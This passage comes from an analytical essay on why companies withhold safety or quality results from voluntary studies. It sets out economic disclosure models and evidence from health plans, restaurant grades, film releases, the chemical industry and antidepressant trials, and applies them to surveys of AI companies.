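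Costs may also depend on the result. For example, legal risk may grow with the number of incidents. Suppose the cost falls steadily from 0.2 for the worst company to 0 for the best, again averaging 0.1. The threshold then rises from 0.2 to 0.29, and the participants' average rises from 0.60 to 0.64. Legal risk of this kind thus creates more bias than a cost of the same average size that is unrelated to safety, such as the time spent filling in a form.

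If the cost is instead proportional to the score, unraveling can still happen. If disclosure always takes a fifth of a company's value, the best company in any silent group with scores from 0 to T would keep 0.8T by disclosing, compared with T/2 by staying silent. It therefore discloses, and so does the next best company. Bertomeu and colleagues show more generally that full disclosure is possible as long as no company's cost exceeds the value of its result. The common claim that a disclosure cost implies some silence is therefore wrong in general, though it holds for the fixed cost in the basic example.

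Their analysis also shows that the same costs can lead to more than one outcome. In one example, companies come from two groups, one usually more valuable than the other, and disclosure costs 3. Investors might value a silent company at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8, and the companies' resulting choices would make any of these estimates correct. At 2.9, investors assume that a silent company probably belongs to the weaker group, so most of the stronger group discloses. At 5.8, many of the stronger companies stay silent too, so investors judge silence less harshly. AI companies may also fall into a more careful and a less careful group. If so, the amount of disclosure could depend partly on what readers have come to expect, and a study that few companies answer in its first year might keep getting few answers even if no company's costs are high.

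Under the cost model, then, silence is a bad sign, but a weaker one when disclosure is more costly. If a company won't confirm something that is easy to check and reveals no secrets, such as whether it has a whistleblower policy, readers can reasonably suspect that the answer is bad. They can infer much less if it won't let outsiders examine an unreleased model.

### When the company may have nothing to disclose

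In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information, such as an earnings forecast, that would change a firm's share price but not its future earnings. Competitors gain nothing from such information, so the kind of cost Verrecchia described does not obviously explain the silence. Dye's answer was that investors do not know whether the manager has the information. Jung and Kwon developed the model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Later models vary the kind of evidence, but in the cases that *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews, unraveling again fails because a sender who has no evidence cannot prove that they have none.

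In the example, let p be the probability that a company has measured its score. Companies without data have to stay silent. Assume for now that they are no better or worse than others, so their average score is 1/2. Companies with data disclose if their score is above a threshold T. Because disclosure is free, T must equal the score that readers expect from a silent company.

The silent companies consist of a share 1 − p without data, averaging 1/2, and a share pT that have data but are hiding it, averaging T/2. Setting the average of the whole silent group equal to T gives:

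[(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] / [(1 − p) + pT] = T

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is T = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If three quarters of the companies have data, √(1 − p) is 1/2 and the threshold is 1/3. A quarter of all companies have nothing to report, and another quarter (a third of the three quarters with data) are hiding a result. The other half disclose results that average 2/3, above the true average of 1/2. The silent half average 1/3. Companies with bad results benefit from staying silent because readers can't distinguish them from companies that never ran the test.

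The share of silent companies always comes to √(1 − p), and the results for other values of p are as follows:

| Chance that a company has data | Threshold | Average of disclosed results | Share of companies silent | Share of silent companies hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.71 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.62 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.55 | 10% | 90% |

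Silence can protect a company with poor results if readers think it might have no data, even if that is unlikely. If only one company in a hundred lacks data, nine others can still benefit from staying silent, but these are the companies with very poor results, because readers correctly suspect that most silent companies are hiding something. If half of the companies lack data, a silent company is more likely to have none than to be hiding it.

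The threshold in this model is always below the true average, so a company that knows it is better than average always discloses its results. If a company with clearly good results withholds them, readers should look for a high disclosure cost, since doubt about whether the company has data can't explain its silence.

Smith suggests choosing between the two models according to what outsiders know about the firm. When managers obviously have the information, as with profits by division, a disclosure cost is the more plausible explanation for silence. Dye's model suits cases such as drug trials, whose results arrive at times that outsiders cannot predict. The same test applies to AI companies, question by question. Every company knows whether it has a policy for whistleblowers and whether it has paid outsiders to test its models. But Dombrowski and colleagues found that leading companies rarely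 test models both with and without safeguards, so a company may well not know whether its model can help with a cyberattack when the safeguards are off.

Assuming that untested companies are average is probably too generous in AI, because a company that has not looked for a danger may be less careful in other ways. Suppose that companies without data average only 1/4 while those with data still average 1/2. When three quarters have data, the threshold for publishing falls from 0.33 to 0.19. Silence now looks worse, so more of the companies that have run the test publish the result. Ignorance is therefore a good excuse only as long as readers don't hold it against a company. A company can also stay ignorant on purpose by not running a test, which is a problem for compulsory disclosure as well.

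The simplest way to reduce the doubt is to ask each company whether it ran the test, separately from what it found. A company could still lie and say it had no data, but a staff member or a later document could expose the lie. If it declined to answer this question too, readers would have more reason to suspect a bad result.

#### Publishing only the best results

Outsiders may also be unsure how many results a company has. Milgrom analyzed a salesman who has N pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only k. The salesman reports the k best, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

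Suppose an AI company has ten test results, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and publishes the best three. Those three average about 0.82, on average, although the expected average of all ten is only 0.5. A reader who knows there were ten tests can correct most of this bias. The third-best result is about 0.73 on average, so the seven unpublished results lie below that and average about 0.36, which brings the estimated average for all ten back to 0.5. But a reader who doesn't know about the other seven can't make this correction, because three excellent results could be the best of ten or the only three the company obtained. This matters when a company picks which evaluations to put in a safety report, or which of several models to submit to a study.

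### When some readers overlook the silence

In the models so far, readers always notice when a company stays silent and reason correctly about why. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, assume instead that some readers do not. They draw on psychological research which found that people learn less from events that don't happen than from events that do. To see that silence is bad news, readers have to notice it and then think through the company's motives.

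Suppose a share λ of readers ignore silence and still value a silent company at 1/2, while the rest correctly value it at T/2. If the company cares about its average reputation among readers, the value of silence is λ/2 + (1 − λ)T/2. Setting this equal to T gives T = λ/(1 + λ).

If half of readers are naive in this way, the threshold is 1/3, so the companies that disclose average 2/3 and the silent ones average 1/6. If a fifth are naive, the threshold is 1/6 and the companies that disclose average 0.58. Even if every reader were naive, the better half of companies would still disclose, because readers would otherwise assume they were average.

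The "missing at random" assumption, that silent companies resemble the participants, is a more damaging mistake. In the example, if a share λ of readers make it, they value silence at (1 + T)/2, the participants' average, and the threshold rises to λ. If half of readers make this mistake, half of all companies stay silent and the participants average 3/4. Each weak company that drops out raises the participants' average, and so raises the credit these readers give to silent companies, which encourages more companies to drop out. Researchers who make the assumption therefore misread the data and also reward companies for staying out.

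The readers who matter most to a company are those whose opinion affects its business. A few specialists may understand why a company is missing from a study, but they put little pressure on it if its customers don't understand. Careful readers don't necessarily protect careless ones, either. In *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) studied markets in which some buyers don't draw the right conclusion when a seller withholds information. They found that sellers can exploit these buyers even when sellers compete and many other buyers are sophisticated, and that campaigns to educate consumers can make things worse.

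Inattention can also encourage disclosure. Hirshleifer and colleagues point out that some readers ignore what companies disclose, which makes publishing a poor result less damaging. In the example, if half of the readers ignore silence and a quarter ignore disclosures, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/4. If readers are as likely to ignore disclosures as silence, every company discloses. Silent companies are protected because readers pay more attention to published results than to missing ones.

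This last conclusion depends on disclosure being free. Suppose that it costs 0.1, and that 60% of readers never hear about a study, so they react to neither results nor silence. Only the remaining 40% can reward a company for taking part, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5. An obscure study can therefore have more selection bias than a famous one with the same questions. Hirshleifer and colleagues also show that a striking disclosure in one area can distract people from a missing one elsewhere. For example, readers following the launch of a new AI model may not notice that its developer skipped a safety survey.

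If a company withdraws without readers hearing of it, even careful readers cannot hold its absence against it, so the pressure to disclose disappears.

### Telling the explanations apart

With suitable numbers, the three models produce the same participants:

| Why companies stay silent | Share silent | Average of companies that disclose | Average of silent companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure costs 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
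| A quarter of companies have no data | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Half of readers ignore silence | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

In every model, companies with data disclose if they score above 1/3, and the participants' average is too high by 1/6. A researcher therefore can't tell from the published scores which model is right. The participation rate helps a little, because the same threshold implies more silent companies in the second model. Otherwise the researcher needs evidence from outside the scores, such as signs that a company ran the test or what disclosure would have cost it.

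The right response also depends on the explanation. If disclosure takes too much work or puts trade secrets at risk, a shorter form or better protection of those secrets would bring in more companies. If readers doubt whether a company has data, it would help to establish who ran which tests. If readers overlook silence, somebody has to point it out to them. Several of these problems may well exist at once. A company could have a real trade secret, a plausible claim never to have run the test, and customers who wouldn't notice its silence.

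Dranove and Jin mention a model in which a seller with good results stays silent because disclosing now could oblige it to disclose again later, when its results may be worse. An AI company whose latest model did unusually well on a safety test might likewise stay silent if it doubted that its next model would do as well.

### When audiences want different things

So far, we have assumed that everyone considers a higher score better. That is reasonable for measures of how well a company secures its models against theft, but not for tests of dangerous capabilities. A result showing that a model can find serious flaws in software may alarm regulators but impress investors.

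Economists have studied a similar conflict between investors and competitors. Smith explains that a firm's decision to disclose depends on whether its good news is also good news for its rivals. A firm discloses a cost advantage that only it has, because the news pleases investors and discourages rivals. It may stay silent about strong demand for a product that others could also sell, because that news would please investors but lead rivals to expand. For an AI company, evidence that its own model is safe would be news of the first kind. A cheap new safety method that any rival could copy is closer to the second, so a company might withhold it even though it works.

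In a model that Smith attributes to Wagenhofer (1990), a firm may disclose only moderate results because good news makes another party more likely to act against it. The same can happen in the running example if the scores measure a dangerous capability. Suppose investors value a company at the capability they believe it has, while a regulator restricts any company whose capability it estimates to be above 7/8. Suppose also that the restrictions would cost a company more than it could ever gain from investors.

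Every company above 7/8 then stays silent. Those below 7/8 disclose if their capability is higher than s, the capability readers expect of a silent company. The silent companies are therefore those from 0 to s and those from 7/8 to 1, and their average capability must equal s. This gives 64s² + 16s − 15 = 0, whose positive solution is s = 3/8.

Half of the companies disclose, all with capabilities between 3/8 and 7/8. The most dangerous models all belong to silent companies, but a researcher who looks only at averages would miss this, because the participants' average is 5/8 and the whole industry's is 1/2. One in four silent companies is above the regulator's line, compared with one in eight of all companies. A company's silence therefore lowers a reader's best guess about its capability from 1/2 to 3/8 but doubles the chance that it is above the line. The regulator looks only at its best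 guess, so it leaves the silent companies alone. A regulator more concerned about the worst case would investigate them.

Whether a company discloses also depends on what competitors or regulators would do anyway. In a model of market entry by Darrough and Stoughton (1990), which Smith also describes, an established firm wants to impress investors without attracting a competitor. If the competitor will probably enter anyway, the firm has little to lose by disclosing, and unraveling returns. Withholding helps the firm when the competitor's decision depends on the firm's news. By the same reasoning, an AI company has the strongest motive to hide a dangerous-capability result when regulators are undecided and the result could sway them. If strict rules are already certain, the company may as well show investors what its model can do.

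The conflict affects some kinds of safety data more than others. A low number of serious incidents should reassure both regulators and investors, so silence about incidents is more likely to be a sign of bad results. But a company that is silent about dangerous capabilities could have either an unimpressive model or an alarming one, and readers need other evidence, such as the model's scores on public benchmarks, to tell which.

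### When strong companies can afford silence

Another possibility is that the best companies stay silent because they have nothing to prove. Economists call this countersignaling. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) as an example of how skeptical readers can lead some informed parties to reveal bad news and withhold good news. Countersignaling depends on readers having another source of information, which already separates the strongest companies from the weakest but may underrate those in between.

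In a simple example, equal numbers of companies are weak, middling and strong, with scores of 0, 1/2 and 1. A company that discloses loses 0.1 on the same scale. Readers also look at each company's public record, including its published research and past incidents. The record looks good for every strong company, one in four middling companies, and no weak ones. A company must decide whether to disclose before it knows how readers will judge its record.

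If readers expect only middling companies to disclose, they will take a silent company with a good record for a strong one and a silent company with a poor record for a weak one. A strong company then gets 1 by staying silent and 0.9 by disclosing, so it stays silent. A middling company that stayed silent would be taken for strong a quarter of the time and for weak otherwise, giving it an expected value of 0.25. It gets 0.4 by disclosing, so it discloses. A weak company gains nothing from disclosure, so only middling companies disclose, as readers expected.

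The participants' average in this case is 1/2, which happens to be the true average. But the study includes neither the best companies nor the worst, so it doesn't show how widely safety varies. An unbiased average therefore doesn't mean that the participants are representative.

Countersignaling does not seem to explain who answered the 2026 AI Safety Index survey, since the companies with the three highest grades all replied. It might better explain why a well-regarded company would decline a demanding study that asks it to repeat work it has already published. Such a refusal is weak evidence of a problem when the public record includes detailed safety reports and a history of outside testing, but it deserves more suspicion from a company with a thin or troubling record, even if the stated reason is the same.

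## Do companies in other industries hide poor results, and does the public notice?

To find out whether silent companies have worse results, researchers need to see what those companies withheld, and usually they can't. Sometimes, though, an accreditor, a health inspector or a pollution register has the results anyway. In other cases, a company publishes one year and stops the next, so researchers can look at its earlier scores.

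### Health plans that stopped reporting

In the 1990s many Americans belonged to a health maintenance organization (HMO), an insurer that largely limits patients to its own network of doctors. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a nonprofit that accredits HMOs, collected standardized quality scores from them, such as the share of women aged 52 to 69 who had recently had a mammogram. Participation was voluntary, and an HMO could submit its scores, refuse to let the NCQA publish them, and remain eligible for accreditation.

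McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, tracked which HMOs published quality scores in 1997, 1998 and 1999. Of the 329 plans that published in 1997, 161 (49%) had stopped a year later. Of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 (23%) had stopped by 1999. The researchers ranked the plans on nine measures. Adjusted for plan type and data collection method, the odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high for the bottom third as for the top third in the first year, and 5.7 times as high in the second. The second figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 17.7), but even its lower end is a large difference.

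The cost of gathering data doesn't explain most of these withdrawals, because just over half of the plans that stopped publishing still collected their scores and sent them to the NCQA. Some executives may have thought the comparison unfair, since not every plan's data had been audited. McCormick and colleagues had no direct evidence of motives, but they think the most likely one was fear of another low score. They had to use each plan's previous score in place of the one it withheld. They expect this understates the link between low scores and withdrawal, because a weak plan that improved would probably have kept publishing.

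While some plans stopped publishing their scores, 130 others started in 1998. This turnover can raise the published average without any plan improving, because the weakest plans are the most likely to stop. The NCQA took the better scores of the plans that published as evidence that its monitoring worked, but McCormick and colleagues thought that plans were gaming the system. A 1998 NCQA report included data on plans that withheld their scores, but it covered only 88 of the 161 that had stopped publishing.

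Critics told HealthDay, for *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002), that the findings rested on old data. Since 1999, the NCQA had required plans to report publicly if they wanted accreditation. The earlier data still show how plans behaved when reporting was voluntary.

Thompson, Pinidiya and colleagues (2003), in *Health plan quality-of-care information is undermined by voluntary reporting*, examined the withheld scores. They used eight measures of women's health that 493 plans had submitted in 1998. About 40% of the plans had restricted public access to at least one result, and these plans did worse, even after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Five of the measures appear below, each given as the percentage of eligible women who received the service.

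| Measure | Average, public plans | Average, restricting plans | Lowest public plan | Lowest restricting plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | 73 | 68 | 47 | 47 |
| Pap test | 73 | 68 | 41 | 13 |
| Early prenatal care | 85 | 80 | 30 | 5 |
| Checkup after birth | 69 | 63 | 19 | 2 |
| Access to general care, ages 20–44 | 85 | 82 | 9 | 48 |

Because both sets of scores are available, we can calculate the selection bias. For mammograms, 187 of the 469 plans restricted access to their scores, and their average was 5 points lower than that of the public plans. The public plans' average was therefore about 2 points higher than the average for all plans. Weighting by the number of eligible women reduces the error to about 1 point, because the restricting plans were smaller.

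The error in the worst score could be much larger than the error in the average, which was only 1 or 2 points. Among plans with public scores, the worst gave Pap tests to 41% of its patients, but a plan that kept its scores private had reported 13%. The pattern isn't universal, because the lowest score for general care belonged to a plan with public scores. Some of the very low figures may also reflect poor records, since Thompson and colleagues note that many plans that kept their scores private could not demonstrate that they had provided the care. Of the 630 insurance companies that ran such plans, 297 had submitted nothing, so nobody could calculate the full bias.

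#### Competition and the decision to disclose

In the simplest version of unraveling, a company's decision to disclose doesn't depend on how many competitors it has. Jin (2005) tested this in *Competition and disclosure incentives* with data on 901 HMOs from 1991 to 1998. Each additional competitor made an HMO about 10% less likely to first apply for accreditation at any given time. Counties with more HMOs got their first applicant sooner and were more likely to have at least one, but less likely to have every HMO apply.

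Jin proposes that HMOs used disclosure to set themselves apart. The first HMO to disclose gains much more than the fifth, because its rivals are still silent. If so, a company's silence in a crowded market is weaker evidence of very poor quality, because it depends partly on whether other companies have already disclosed. But Jin warns that the data show only a correlation, since HMOs that disclose may just prefer to expand into areas with few rivals.

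### Salad dressing and restaurants

Some results, such as the fat content of salad dressing, cost almost nothing to disclose, and everybody knows the company has them. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after a 1990 American law made nutrition labels compulsory. According to Jin's summary of the study, disclosure before the law was far from complete, and every firm that disclosed sold a relatively healthy product, such as a low-fat or fat-free dressing.

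This agrees with the theory about who discloses first, but unraveling should have continued until only the fattiest dressings had no label. The makers surely knew their own recipes, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the explanation. Buyers may have overlooked the missing labels, or some may have liked a rich dressing, in which case the maker of a moderately fatty one had little to gain from labeling it.

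Restaurant hygiene is a better test, because inspectors have already measured every restaurant and nearly all diners want clean ones. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that diners became more responsive to hygiene, inspection scores rose, and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell. Some municipalities in the county required restaurants to post the cards, and others let them choose. Hygiene improved substantially in both groups, and Jin describes the economic difference between them as minimal. Voluntary disclosure can therefore work almost as well as compulsory disclosure, at least under favorable conditions.

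Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced restaurant inspection grades from A to D in 2011. Inspections remained compulsory, but each restaurant could choose whether the county posted its grade online. In *Incomplete Disclosure* (2016), Bederson, Jin and colleagues examined inspections from 2007 to 2013 and found that only 58% of those under the new system led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose, as expected. But among restaurants with an A, the cleanest were less likely to post it than those that had only just earned it.

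After considering several explanations, Bederson and colleagues settled on a mixture of signaling and countersignaling, in which the cleanest restaurants don't need to post their grades. *False Modesty*, a theoretical paper that discusses the same case, examines whether people take boasting about good news as a bad sign. Under either explanation, the posted grades leave out many of the worst restaurants and some of the best, so they understate how much cleanliness varies across the county.

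Nondisclosure was also easier to notice in Los Angeles, where a diner outside a restaurant could see that the window had no card. A diner in Maricopa would have had to look the restaurant up. This may help explain why voluntary posting worked better in Los Angeles, although the studies did not test it directly.

### Do readers notice?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which one player, the sender, chose whether to reveal information that mattered to another, the receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so receivers should have treated silence as a very bad sign. Many were not skeptical enough until repeated feedback taught them what silence usually meant.

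The researchers also asked players what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they thought receivers would react, and those beliefs were accurate on average. Withholding was therefore a sensible response to receivers who gave silent senders too much credit. If companies judge their audience equally well, a company may stay silent because it has noticed that silence does it little harm.

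A laboratory game removes most of the other reasons for silence, such as trade secrets and legal risk, so it is good evidence that insufficient skepticism alone can stop unraveling. It can't show how often this happens in a real market. The feedback result is probably the most relevant to safety data. Receivers in a game can find out within a minute what a sender was hiding, but someone who reads a study of AI companies may never find out what the missing companies would have reported, and so has little opportunity to learn.

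Film studios normally show a new film to critics before it opens, but they hold back about one in ten, according to Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012). Camerer and Lovallo report that these films tend to be below average. If audiences had learned this from the feedback they get, withholding a film should not raise its revenue. But Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that opening without reviews was associated with 10 to 30% more domestic revenue. Fans also tended to be disappointed by these films, which suggests that some had expected better.

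An earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review*, with 856 films, put the gain at 15% and found none in foreign markets or in DVD sales. This would be expected if the gain came from moviegoers not knowing a film's quality, since reviews and word of mouth have usually spread by the time it reaches DVD. The researchers estimated that moviegoers think only one or two steps ahead about the studio's motives. In the earlier unraveling example, readers who reasoned this way would stop lowering their estimate of a silent company at roughly 1/4 or 1/8.

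The film data have their own selection problem, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Studios may choose to withhold films whose fans don't care what critics think, and those films might have earned just as much with bad reviews. Studios also withheld surprisingly few films (7% in the earlier sample) if doing so was that profitable. The researchers suggest that studios overestimate how sophisticated moviegoers are. In the laboratory, by contrast, senders judged their audience correctly.

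The evidence on health plans also suggests that customers often don't avoid plans that withhold data, or have no opportunity to. McCormick and colleagues point out that many employers offered only one plan, and even large employers chose mainly on price. Patients had trouble understanding quality data and seldom used it. In the research Jin reviews, people responded to accreditation and overall ratings but not to the specific scores behind them. A plan that withheld a poor score on one measure may therefore have lost few customers, even if anyone who studied the data closely would have been suspicious.

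### A program that attracted the dirtier companies

In all of these cases, the companies that disclosed were on average better than those that didn't. In the American chemical industry, however, the worse performers were more likely to take part in the industry's own program, Responsible Care. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association launched the program in 1989 as a set of principles and codes on pollution, safety and relations with local communities, and required all its members to adopt them. Jennifer Nash compared such codes across trade associations and found that they arise in industries that people see as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

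The codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association required no outside checks, and when King and Lenox wrote *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), it had never expelled a member for falling short.

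King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions to the government. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same part of the industry. Companies with higher emissions than expected were more likely to be members, as were large companies, well-known ones and those in dirtier lines of business.

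Members didn't improve faster than non-members either, and in the simpler models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members were still improving.

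King and Lenox suggest two reasons why dirtier companies would join. A company with poor environmental management has the most to learn from others, and the most to gain from a "smoke screen" that makes it look like the cleaner members, for example if an accident leads to a lawsuit. Wanting to learn is a respectable reason, and the data can't show which reason mattered more. The researchers also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully, and that the program may have improved things the study did not measure.

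Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, criticized the earlier study for inadequately handling self-selection and using poor data on plants' output. To correct for selection bias statistically, they used a variable that affects whether a plant participates but not how much it pollutes. A company joins Responsible Care for all its plants at once, so pressure on one plant can bring in another. In their example, local political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey could make Dow more likely to join without directly changing pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

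They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee, a rough substitute for pollution relative to output. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9%, enough to cancel out about a year of the industry's usual progress. They compared their results with and without the correction and concluded that companies that found pollution harder to reduce were the most likely to join. This supports King and Lenox's main finding with a stronger method, although the correction assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another.

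The industry later tightened Responsible Care. Responding to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits the research with helping to improve the program. King also says that successful programs often use third parties to check compliance. But Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' plants still had higher emissions than other plants, and that introducing third-party certification in 2005 did not measurably change how fast members' emissions fell relative to those of other plants. One possible reason is that certifying how a company manages pollution doesn't show customers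 or neighbors how much it emits.

### Does joining expose results or confer a good name?

Publishing health-plan scores and joining Responsible Care were both voluntary, but they attracted different kinds of companies. The programs differed mainly in what they revealed about participants. An HMO that published its scores showed how well it did, while a chemical company that joined Responsible Care showed only that it had joined. A company with poor results has a reason to stay out of a program that exposes them, but it may have the strongest reason to join one that only gives its members a good name.

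A variation on the earlier disclosure example shows this. Suppose companies' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Outsiders can judge each non-member by its own record but can't tell members apart, so they value every member at the members' average. Membership brings a benefit b, such as legal protection. If the companies below a threshold T join, their average is T/2, and a company at the threshold is indifferent between joining and staying out when T/2 + b = T, which gives T = 2b. With a benefit of 0.1, only the worst fifth of companies join. In the earlier example, where disclosure cost 0.1, the worst fifth were instead the ones that stayed silent.

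If readers don't work this out, the program attracts more companies. Suppose they assume that members average 1/2, the same as the whole industry. Every company below 0.6 then joins, and the members' true average is 0.3. Real programs are less clear-cut, because large and famous companies have their own reason to join. Du Pont, for example, had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it could gain from improving that reputation even if smaller companies did nothing.

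Before 1999, the NCQA's program made an HMO's accreditation public but let the HMO keep its quality scores private. The NCQA sent doctors to review each applicant and published denials, but it rejected only 4% of applications in 1998, so accreditation alone did little to distinguish good plans from mediocre ones. People needed the scores to judge how well a plan cared for its patients, and weaker plans were more likely to withhold them.

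The same distinction applies to AI companies. In the AI Safety Index survey, reviewers see a company's practices and grade it by name, which should deter companies with poor practices from taking part. Outsiders learn little about a company's safety from its membership of the Frontier Model Forum, because members share information about risks mainly with each other. METR's 2026 report falls in between, because it named the participants but not which of them had a given problem. A company with weak monitoring could therefore get credit for openness, and useful advice from METR, without the public learning of the weakness. It would still have to trust METR with the evidence, which might deter a company with something serious to hide. We can't tell from theory alone whether a study of this kind attracts the more careful companies or the more troubled ones.

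## What did medicine learn from clinical trials that were never published?

For decades, drug companies could largely choose which trial results to publish in medical journals, but they had to show the regulator a fuller set. Researchers who later compared the two could measure publication bias, the distortion that arises because favorable results are more likely to be published.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem" in 1979 and described its worst case. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. If 100 teams test a useless treatment, about five will find a significant effect by luck. If journals print those five studies and the other 95 stay in file drawers, every published study of the treatment will wrongly suggest that it has an effect.

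### The antidepressant trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a nearly complete record of the trials companies run to get their drugs approved, including trials that are never published. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug, and must specify in advance how it will measure and analyze the outcome. It later reports the results using those methods and submits the raw data so that FDA statisticians can check its analysis. The company therefore can't leave out a failed trial or switch to a more favorable outcome afterward.

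Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared these files with journal articles in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. Erick Turner had been an FDA reviewer, and Rosenthal was a co-author. They looked for an article on each of 74 trials, which had 12,564 patients and tested 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. If they found nothing in databases or reference lists, they contacted the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline.

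| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgment | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 22 were never published and 11 were published in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result. The other three were published as not positive. A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared successful. The FDA considered 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive.

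Missing trials explain only about half of that gap. If all 51 articles had agreed with the FDA, 37 of them (73%) would have looked positive. The rest comes from the 11 misleading articles. In all 11 trials, the planned main outcome was not significant, and the article presented a different, positive result as the main one. Nine of the articles left out the planned outcome. The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will look positive by chance. A useless drug with a 5% chance of looking effective on any one outcome has a 40% chance of looking effective on at least one of ten independent outcomes.

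The drugs also looked stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as how much more patients improved on the drug than on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation. On this scale 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the articles overstated the benefit by about a third overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

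The simple version of Meng's formula, which multiplies the missing share by the difference between the groups, works well here. By the FDA's figures, the average effect was 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones. The unpublished trials had 27% of the patients, and 27% of the difference is 0.06, which is how far 0.37 is above the true average of 0.31. Published articles overstated the average by another 0.04 because they reported larger effects than the FDA had found in the same trials. The correlation between a trial having a positive result and being published was 0.63, compared with 0.78 between AI companies' grades and whether they answered the 2026 AI Safety Index survey.

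Publishing every trial would not have removed the bias. Every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) was published, yet *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a later study that reused the data, found that the drug's effect was still 10% smaller in the FDA's files than in the journals.

Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined all its trials. If the true effect size were 0.31, a trial with 75 patients on the drug and 75 on placebo would reach significance just under half the time. Many of the "failed" trials therefore probably missed significance by chance, even though the drug worked modestly.

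Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the results or journals had turned them down. They also discuss the objection that some trials had flaws and did not deserve publication. They reply that well-funded companies ran these trials to international guidelines, and that patients who took a risk to participate were owed a public explanation if the results never appeared. Their count of unpublished trials is probably slightly too high, because they ignored articles that covered several trials at once.

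### Newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the 30 trials, which included 13,747 patients, were again positive. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of the negative trials for the older drugs (4 of 37 in the follow-up's count; the original paper had 3 of 36).

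Six of the other eight negative trials were never published. The remaining two were published only in a joint article that pooled them and did not use the planned method for handling patients who had dropped out. The pooled result was significant and appeared in the abstract, while the two trials' separate failures appeared on the fifth page of the results. When the researchers pooled the same trials by the planned method, they found an effect of only 0.10, which was not significant.

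The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, so the inflation had halved from 0.10 to 0.05. It fell to about zero when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. The two newest drugs showed no reporting bias, but vilazodone had five unpublished negative trials and looked 75% more effective in the journals (0.28) than in the files (0.16).

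New rules on registering trials and reporting results came into force between the two groups of drugs, and Turner and colleagues think these probably played a major role in improving reporting. They add that antidepressants had attracted so many lawsuits and critical articles that reporting might have improved anyway, so it may have improved less for drugs that drew less attention.

### Reboxetine

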